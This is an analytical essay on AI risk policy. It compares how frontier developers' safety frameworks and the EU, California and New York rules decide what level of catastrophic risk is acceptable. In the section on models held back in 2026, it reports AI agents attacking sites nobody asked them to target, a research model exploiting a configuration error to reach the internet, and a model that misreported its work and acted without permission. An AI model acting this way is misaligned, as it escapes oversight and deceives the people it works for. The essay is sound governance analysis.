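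Williams and Freund, two GovAI researchers, were at first mostly critical of the change and later more positive. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they explain that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if others were careless. It now begins with weaker promises and will strengthen them if others are careful or if it has a clear lead. They think this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risk. They also think a real pause would have been a more convincing warning than a report that describes a high risk and then justifies accepting it, and that other companies might copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They argue that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

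Anthropic's defenders doubt that it would ever have paused. They argue that keeping both the promise and the exception would have given the company a reason to claim that its marginal risk was small, whether or not this was true. They prefer an honest statement of what it will do, especially as it has kept its existing safeguards and will now publish more about models it uses internally. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's candour, but it doesn't show that the resulting risk is acceptable. The people exposed to that risk benefit only from the safeguards a company actually uses.

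### Is it a defence that everyone else does the same?

Judge Learned Hand considered whether an industry's common practice can excuse a missing precaution in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs without working radios were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Other tugs on the route had heard the weather reports by radio and taken shelter. The tugs' owner could say that most tug companies did not supply radios, but Hand answered that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that courts have the last word and some precautions are so important that a company must take them even if no one else does. He added that there was no settled custom about radios in any case, since some tugs had them.

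By this reasoning, M's developer could not defend a missing filter just by showing that its rivals had none. But a developer making the marginal-risk argument also claims that the filter would not have helped, because an attacker blocked by M might have switched to another model. A tug's radio, by contrast, would have warned its captain whatever equipment other tugs carried.

Williams and colleagues compare this defence with a problem in asbestos cases. Suppose a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill without its asbestos. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a death that they caused together. A developer that installed a safeguard and later removed it would be in an especially weak position,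 because it could hardly claim not to have foreseen the danger.

A developer's fair share of the blame for a risk can differ from how much its restraint would reduce that risk. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter disagreed, giving the example of three developers that each independently have an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 99.2 per cent, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96 per cent.

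This reply works because the assumed risks are so high. But if ten developers each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, removing one would cut the total risk by about a tenth. When risks are small, one developer holding back makes a real difference unless attackers can easily go elsewhere or a rival takes its place. Anthropic's argument depends on a rival taking its place, which is plausible but hard to test, and which every company in a race would like to believe. Koessler and colleagues point out that if developers count the risks they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

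Developers could reduce the risk much more by acting together. If M alone has the available filter, the total falls from 11 in 10,000 to about 10 in 10,000, because most of the attackers the filter stops will use a rival's model instead. If every model had an equally good filter, and attackers could not get through by trying one model after another, the total would fall to about 1 in 10,000. A developer that believes its own restraint is nearly useless therefore has a strong reason to support a rule that also binds its rivals.

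### Model M among its rivals

Even if M's developer is right about its rivals, it should install the available filter. The filter would cut the expected deaths that M adds to the total from 10 a year to 1. That prevents 9 deaths a year, compared with 90 if attackers had no other model to use. At $20 million a year, the filter would cost about $2.2 million per death prevented, well below the $13 million that the US Department of Transportation would accept. The cost would exceed $13 million per death prevented only if more than about 98 per cent of successful attackers would have succeeded with a rival's model.

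If the ceiling is 1 in 100,000 a year, whether M passes depends on which risk the regulator measures. With the available filter, M has an absolute risk of 1 in 10,000, which is ten times too high, but a marginal risk of 1 in 100,000, which just passes. A regulator that used the marginal figure would make M easier to approve because other companies had released dangerous models. If those companies later improved their safeguards, M's marginal risk would rise, and M could fail without having changed.

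Comparing M with its rivals can also make it look worse. Suppose a competing chatbot makes 0.5 serious errors per 1,000 medical questions, half M's rate. If all of M's users would otherwise have asked that chatbot, releasing M would cause 50 more deaths a year, even though M is safer than human advisers. A developer that cites less safe rivals to justify releasing a model should also have to count the safer ones.

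## Which standards do developers' own safety frameworks apply?

Frontier developers have written their own rules for deciding when a model's remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind state their limits mainly in words, such as "strong argument" and "sufficiently minimized", whereas an aviation regulator would give a number. How safe a model must be therefore depends on how the company's leaders interpret those words. The best evidence of how they interpret them is the models and training runs they held back in 2026.

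### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four capability thresholds and, for each one, recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that the danger is under control. For example, if a model could help someone with basic technical training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, its developer should show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm", whether they use the model or steal it.

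Anthropic's framework is closest to the absolute standard, because a developer can't make up for a weak safety argument by pointing to the model's benefits. But Anthropic does not say how large an increase in risk would be significant. It says AI is changing too fast for anyone to specify the right tests and safeguards in advance. It also admits that companies may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, and would prefer outside bodies to judge.

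A test that measures an increase also needs a baseline. For models that could help develop new kinds of weapons, Anthropic suggests measuring the increase against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date is a strength because a rival's dangerous release can't raise the baseline. Anthropic gives no such date for known weapons.

The company does not promise to follow all its own recommendations.

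| Capability threshold | What Anthropic says about its own safeguards |
|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Expects to meet its recommendation continuously, without a guarantee |
| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Will apply at least the safeguards it uses for known weapons, but recommends a higher standard for the industry |
| Misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems | Expects to meet its recommendation continuously, without a guarantee |
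| Automation of AI research | Expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but cannot guarantee a level of safety |

For known weapons, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing filters, security and tests by outside attackers. It lists the most plans for automated research, which it thinks could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. For example, it will keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. It promises least about misaligned AI, for which it will only report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk.

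In its regular risk reports, Anthropic must also explain whether it believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". This resembles the risk-utility test in product law, except that Anthropic does not have to consider whether a safer design was available. A very useful model could pass even if a cheap safeguard would have removed most of its risk. The company would have to describe the safeguards it uses, but not the ones it rejected.

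Anthropic's own staff write these reports. Chief executive Dario Amodei conceded in a September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The policy requires an outside review only if a model can automate AI research and the published report omits so much that readers couldn't judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one. Reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism could arrive after the decision. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

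### A promise to match better safeguards

Another of Anthropic's promises looks more like the alternative-design standard. If the company has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, and could do the same at comparable or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match or exceed the competitor's performance. The competitor's safeguard is evidence that a safer design is feasible, much as another manufacturer's product might be in an injured person's lawsuit.

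The legal duty is broader than Anthropic's promise. A court can find that a design was feasible even if nobody has used it, whereas the promise takes effect only after a competitor has acted. If every company made only that promise, none would have to act first.

The promise also depends on how a developer's costs compare with its rivals'. Suppose a rival pays $20 million a year for a filter like Model M's, but M's developer would have to pay $60 million because it runs M on different hardware. A promise like Anthropic's would not apply, because the costs are not comparable. But the filter would still prevent 90 expected deaths a year, at about $670,000 per death prevented, far below the $13 million that the US Department of Transportation would accept. A court that compared the filter's cost with the harm it prevents would expect the developer to buy it.

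Even when the promise applies, Anthropic says it will "not necessarily delay" development or deployment while it catches up. It could therefore knowingly release a model less safe than a rival's, provided it was working on an improvement. Under the 1998 Restatement, by contrast, a product can be defective from the day it goes on sale if its maker did not adopt a reasonable alternative design.

There is a reasonable case for this flexibility. A company that stopped work whenever a rival improved something might rarely release anything, and in the earlier calculation, releasing M at once and upgrading it later saved more lives than waiting. However, that plan depends on the upgrade arriving on time, and this promise has no deadline. Anthropic could put one in its published roadmap of safety goals, but it describes those goals as targets it will grade itself against rather than "hard commitments".

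### What OpenAI means by "sufficiently minimized"

OpenAI does not deploy models that reach the "High" capability threshold in its *Preparedness Framework* until their risks are "sufficiently minimized". If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

The phrase "sufficiently minimized" combines two standards. "Minimized" means reduced as far as possible, which suggests the alternative-design standard or the British ALARP duty. "Sufficiently" suggests a level at which the developer may stop, as in the absolute standard. But OpenAI does not state that level as a probability of harm, and the phrase does not specify how much a safeguard may cost before the company can reject it.

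At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group considers each case. The group can recommend deployment, more testing or stronger protection, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and may reject the advice, while a committee of the board oversees them.

OpenAI can release a model even if it reaches the Critical threshold. On 1 September 2026, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach that level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for the release. The thresholds therefore determine when OpenAI must add safeguards, and its leaders decide whether those safeguards are enough.

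OpenAI's other documents from 2026 cover evidence and procedure more than how much risk is acceptable. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, mainly explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI made a more ambitious proposal on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. Ideally the document would be a full safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

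According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's guidelines require a colleague from outside the training team to write a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the team's case, and the team has to reply. Senior leaders from research and safety then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

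The veto lets one worried reviewer stop a training run, but the company's leaders can release a model against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. To prevent misuse, it seems a release should be easier to stop than a training run, because misuse becomes much more likely once the public has access. A veto on training makes more sense for a model that might escape during training, before the company has decided whether to release it.

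OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers research, internal deployment and external deployment. Each model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. For example, before employees use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. These reviews close part of the gap in oversight of internal deployment, but the summary does not specify what level of risk would cause a model to fail.

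### Google DeepMind and Meta

When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve a plan for dealing with it, according to the company's wording in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of companies' plans in 2025. That wording doesn't specify the test these bodies apply. The April 2026 version of the framework also lets the company take rivals' models into account.

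Meta, whose Llama models anyone could download, used a marginal-risk test in its February 2025 framework. The test was whether a specified disaster depended on the particular model being assessed.

| Developer | Words that decide | Closest standard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A "strong argument" against a significant increase in catastrophic risk | Absolute, without a number |
| Anthropic | Risks "justified by corresponding benefits" | A balance of risks and benefits, without a comparison of designs |
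| Anthropic | "A significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard | Alternative-design, without a duty to wait |
| OpenAI | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | Absolute or alternative-design, depending on the reading |
| Google DeepMind | Approval by "appropriate corporate governance bodies" | No fixed standard; rivals' models may count |
| Meta, 2025 | Whether a disaster depends on "this particular model" | None of the four; marginal risk |

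None of these tests uses the human-baseline or user-expectation standard. The frameworks concentrate on catastrophes, for which neither standard works well. Anthropic says that its policy covers only catastrophic risks and that the company handles other harms through its usage policy and research on AI's effects on society.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, compares the frameworks of 12 companies with practice in other dangerous industries. The researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, taken from earlier work on how aviation, nuclear power and finance manage risk.

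Their model framework begins with a risk tolerance, the greatest likelihood and severity of harm the company will accept. The company then chooses a measurable sign that a model is becoming dangerous and states how well its safeguards must work if the sign appears. M's developer might set a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 a year and choose a score on a test of laboratory skills as the warning sign. If ten people a year tried to misuse M, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without a filter, the filter would have to stop 99 in 100 attempts. If the company could not meet that requirement, it should stop developing or deploying the model.

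No company came close to this model. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice in the industry on every criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
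| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating a risk tolerance. Many of their thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. According to the researchers, a company that states no tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily examine it or notice when it changes. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, and seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

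The scores measure what companies wrote down, not what they did, so a careless company could score well by copying its rivals' promises, while a vague framework would score badly even if the company was careful in practice. The researchers acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that their judgements were partly subjective. Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, also led the earlier work that the criteria came from, so the scores show how far companies follow SaferAI's view of good practice.

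They also describe the frameworks as of 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, adding the regular risk reports and the explanation of benefits. The policy still doesn't define a risk tolerance in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm, so the main finding still applies to Anthropic, which scored best.

### What the companies held back in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites this incident and early evidence about Astra's hacking abilities as signs of growing risk. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on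 hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment".

Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20 per cent in computing overhead. The company could have used that computing power for training or for serving customers, so its decision to use it for monitoring shows that a safeguard can be practicable even when it needs quite a lot of computing power.

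OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. EconoTimes reports that the company's monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. Both pauses affected how soon the next models could be ready, though neither was a decision about release.

OpenAI made the clearest release decision on 28 September, when it abandoned its planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff (2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*) that it was worse than its immediate predecessor in two respects. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes acted without the user's permission or turned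 to outside tools that might be unsafe.

This decision is closest to the alternative-design standard. The previous model was a safer design that customers were already using, and OpenAI expected to make later models both safer and more capable. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra denied users some extra ability, but they still had an assistant.

The model's faults would probably also have made it fail the user-expectation standard, because people can tell without expert help that an assistant should not mislead them about its work or act without permission. Jain did not say that the model had reached a new capability threshold, so the thresholds that dominate OpenAI's framework don't explain the company's most prominent decision not to release a model.

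Anthropic's delay, announced on 30 November, came at a much earlier stage. The company put off pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, "from November to January". The quotation is from Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reprints in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also refer to training. The headline of Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) could refer to a release, but the delay did not keep a finished model from the public.

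Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It would use the six-week delay mainly to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the decision. He also called six weeks a very substantial delay, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it.

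A level of safety that must be reached before work continues is an absolute standard, although Anthropic does not say in the passage how it will know that it has reached that level. The delay also partly resembles the alternative-design standard, because the company thought it could make useful improvements within weeks. Anthropic presented the delay as voluntary. In its policy, it promises to delay only in certain competitive situations, but it remains free to be more cautious.

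| Date in 2026 | What the company held back | Reason it gave | Closest standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest run for longer | Security and too little evidence of alignment | Absolute |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception and unauthorised action than in the previous model | Alternative-design |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | Absolute |
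| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Alignment and security below a new, higher standard | Absolute, with a feature of alternative-design |

Companies sometimes accept a serious commercial cost for the sake of safety even when their published rules don't clearly require it, but those rules would also have let them go ahead. An outsider who had read both frameworks could not have predicted that GPT-6.1 Astra would fail or that Anthropic's wait would last six weeks.

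### Would the frameworks require M's filter?

Suppose M could help someone with an undergraduate science degree kill 100,000 people with a known biological weapon. Under Anthropic's policy, M's developer would need the filter. Anthropic promises to keep its filters at least as robust as the first ones it used for such models, along with security and continual testing. This would apply even if M could not cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, the size of harm Anthropic has in mind for new weapons.

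Requiring the developer to explain M's benefits would not be enough to make it install the filter. Without the filter, M prevents 100 deaths a year in medicine and causes 100 expected deaths through catastrophe. If the developer also counted M's value to programmers and students, it could conclude that the benefits justified the risk, even though the filter would remove nine-tenths of the danger for $20 million a year.

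Whether the available filter is good enough depends on what "significantly more likely" means. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. If M adds to that risk and nothing else changes, the figures are as follows.

| Version of M | Risk added each year | Increase over 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
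| No filter | 0.1 percentage points | 33% |
| Available filter | 0.01 percentage points | 3% |
| Better filter | 0.001 percentage points | 0.3% |

An increase of a third is surely significant. An increase of 3 per cent represents 10 expected deaths a year and is ten times a ceiling of 1 in 100,000, though it may look small. Anthropic's executives could reasonably come to either conclusion about the available filter, which is the choice M's developer faces.

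OpenAI's framework would very probably require the filter too, if M reached the High threshold, because a risk that the developer could cut by 90 per cent at a modest cost is not "sufficiently minimized". The word "minimized" might also support waiting six months for the better filter, though "sufficiently" might support not waiting. The framework's provision for matching careless rivals would do little to help a developer that wants no filter, because it requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

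Google DeepMind would probably require a filter if M were the only model of its kind. If similar models with few safeguards were already public, the company could treat that as a reason to accept a higher risk, but its framework would not require it to. Under Meta's 2025 test, M would stay below the critical threshold as long as attackers could cause the same disaster with another model, so this threshold would not require the filter.

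If M's developer published its weights, anyone could remove the filter, and the yearly chance of catastrophe would return to at least 1 in 1,000. A framework for open models must therefore require developers to assess the risk with the safeguards removed. Otherwise, the developer would approve M's release based on the lower risk with the filter in place.

None of the catastrophe rules covers the 100 deaths a year from M's medical errors. A second model to check M's answers would be worth buying under the alternative-design standard if it cost less than $1.30 per answer, but the catastrophe rules would not require it. M's developer could comply with all of them and still leave medical errors to be handled by its other policies and the courts.

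### Are critics asking for the impossible?

The researchers accept that low scores on SaferAI's full set of criteria may be natural in such a young field. They also compare companies with a peer ceiling of 54 per cent, which is based only on practices that appear in at least one company's framework. A company at the median could triple its score by adopting these existing practices.

No company has shown that it can adopt all these practices at once, and the combined burden might be greater than it looks. But this objection is weak for governance, where the peer ceiling is 75 per cent and the median is only 20. Appointing an executive risk officer, for example, requires no scientific breakthrough, yet the median company scored zero on that criterion, while Anthropic's description of its officer scored 75 per cent.

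The criticism is harder to judge for risk analysis, because even the industry's best practices add up to only 39 per cent. It is realistic to ask a company how much risk it would accept, but not to demand a precise probability of catastrophe, since nobody can measure one. British nuclear inspectors published limits for large accidents although they could not confirm them by experience, and an AI developer could do the same while admitting that its estimates are rough.

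OpenAI makes a similar defence, saying that safety cases for AI can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft. This may be true, and insisting on that level of proof would in effect mean asking OpenAI to stop. But a developer without a rigorous case can still delay a release, limit access or train a smaller model. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it used smaller runs to gather evidence before starting its largest one.

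The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the more basic criticism that even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate" and that its pursuit of the lead makes everyone else go faster. Amodei argues that Anthropic can persuade other companies to copy its good practices, and that this "Race to the Top" works best if Anthropic is in the lead. He could answer a demand for AI without risk by saying that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", but Mowshowitz points to an alternative, which is to set an example from second place. Amodei concedes in a footnote that this would still work to some extent, though less powerfully. They disagree about how much influence Anthropic would lose and how much danger its pursuit of the lead adds, and neither has measured these.

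Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. That is a serious objection to an indefinite halt by democratic countries alone, but it does not apply to every pause. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, and Anthropic has put off its next model for at least six weeks. Another delay of that length, with a stated purpose, would be something both companies have already done.

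## What does the law require, and who should set the level of risk?

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves how long to hold back their models in 2026, because no law set a level of safety they had to reach. Laws in Europe, California and New York require the largest developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risk, but let them decide how much of it is acceptable.

### Europe's Code of Practice

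The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced abilities. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, as Kierans and colleagues explain. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. A grace period for enforcement ended a year later, according to GPAI Safeguards, a website about the rules.

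A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes as the default route. Independent experts drafted the Code's safety chapter for the European Commission, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints it. A developer that signs the Code agrees to

- define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached
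- explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable
- justify that method
- leave a safety margin when it applies the method.

A developer may develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. In form this is the absolute standard, since benefits can't offset an excessive risk, but the developer sets the limit itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees the main protection in the requirement to fix the criteria in advance, which stops the developer from relaxing them when a release is due. The developer can still revise its framework between releases, if it records what changed and why and sends the new version to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body.

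The safety margin has to allow for abilities that improve after testing, for tests that miss something and for safeguards that fail. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be. Suppose M's developer is 95 per cent confident that the true risk of catastrophe is no more than 6.7 times its estimate, and uses that factor as its margin. If it sets its limit at 1 in 1,000 a year, its estimate must be no higher than about 1 in 6,700, and M passes with the available filter. If it sets the limit at 1 in 10,000, the estimate must be no higher than about 1 in 67,000, and M needs the better filter. Whether patients wait six months therefore depends on the limit the developer chooses.

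The AI Office could challenge that choice, but perhaps not before the model goes on sale. The developer can submit its full justification as late as that day, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report and the office believes it is acting in good faith. The Code doesn't require the developer to wait for a reply.

Developers need not use outside evaluators or publish a summary of their report on a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the older one on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences. It must also not create a materially different route to harm, and the developer must know of no weaker safeguard or other change that would materially raise the risk.

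This is a comparison with a baseline, like the railway rule that a new system be at least as good as the old. It is stricter than letting a developer point to a careless rival, because the developer needs detailed knowledge of the older model, which must normally have passed a full assessment. However, a model on the market before the Code appeared can also serve as the reference if nobody has good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The rule also applies to each model separately. If M's developer released a second model exactly as safe as M and kept selling both, the second would still qualify, even though the chance of a catastrophe could almost double.

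The Code applies marginal risk more explicitly to model theft. A developer doesn't have to follow the security measures for a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of these things:

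- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition specifies how large the harm must be, but not how likely. It doesn't cover M's medical errors, even though they kill 100 people a year, because each death is a separate incident. It does cover M's knowledge of weapons, unless the public can get substantially similar information from "a source other than a foundation model". M's developer can therefore use a library as the baseline for comparison, but not a rival's chatbot, even if that chatbot already reveals the same information.

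A frontier developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the company reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

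SB 53 applies none of the four standards. The California Legislature noted in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Under SB 53, M's developer could publish a framework that accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of 100,000 deaths and then release M without a filter, as long as it was honest and followed the framework. If the developer had promised a filter in the framework and the filter turned out to be too expensive, it could change the framework and publish the change, with a justification, within 30 days.

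The law does at least make it illegal for a developer to break its published promises. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether developers keep them, and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law also gives developers a new reason to keep their promises vague, since precise ones are easier to break.

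California had considered a stricter rule. According to the California State Assembly, SB 1047 would have banned developers from releasing or using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but thought it should first have better evidence of what would work.

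### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill didn't define "unreasonable", so American courts would probably have read the word as they do in negligence cases, and weighed the danger against the model's usefulness and the cost of precautions.

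The bill also borrowed from the alternative-design standard. If someone else caused the harm with the model's help, the developer was responsible only if "alternative design", security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced it. M's developer would have a weak defense on that point if it had no filter, since one was available for $20 million a year. But the harm also had to be reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. A 1 in 1,000 chance of mass murder is foreseeable but hardly probable, so the prohibition might not have covered the kind of case that worried its supporters.

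Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to change it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had reportedly threatened to veto it or replace it with the text of California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She signed the changes on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, differs from the bill on the points most relevant to this section.

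| | Bill of June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on deployment | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Deaths or serious injuries covered | 100 or more | More than 50 in one incident |
| The developer's own use of a model | Counts as deployment, except for developing and testing models | Regular confidential risk summaries |
| Smaller models trained from a frontier model's output | Covered if the computing cost more than $5 million | No separate rule |
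| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders to stop a violation | Yes | Not among the listed remedies |

The court order in the last row matters more than the fines because it could have taken M off the market. Even the original $10 million was only half the yearly cost of M's filter, so a developer thinking only about money might have paid it.

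Hochul's objection has some merit, because the word "unreasonable" gives developers little idea in advance of what they must do. But lawmakers could have answered it by setting a numerical limit on risk or naming a body to set one. Instead they removed the limit, and the final law, like California's, requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

New York requires more information than California. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, can require further reports. Large developers also need a current disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers ownership and contact details, not safety, so this requirement is only a little like a licence.

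### Federal proposals

Congress does not appear to have passed a general law on frontier AI safety by early December 2026. The White House has mostly tried to limit state rules. In December 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

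Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill on 4 June 2026. It would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, leading developers would face audits twice a year. Roll Call also reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

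Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Under a duty of care, courts would probably return to asking whether precautions were reasonable given their cost. The power to block a model would be new, because an official would have to decide before release what "unsafe" means, which no American official now does.

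### Should developers or courts decide?

The best argument for leaving the decision with developers is that they know the most about their models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 on this basis. Governments face an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while acting too late may mean people get hurt. Under SB 53, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and the state checks what they say. Later laws can then draw on that evidence.

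This is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but better evidence would only show how dangerous M is. Somebody would still have to decide how much danger to allow, and M's developer is a poor choice because it collects the revenue while strangers bear most of the risk. The system for checking is also incomplete. Singer and colleagues want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

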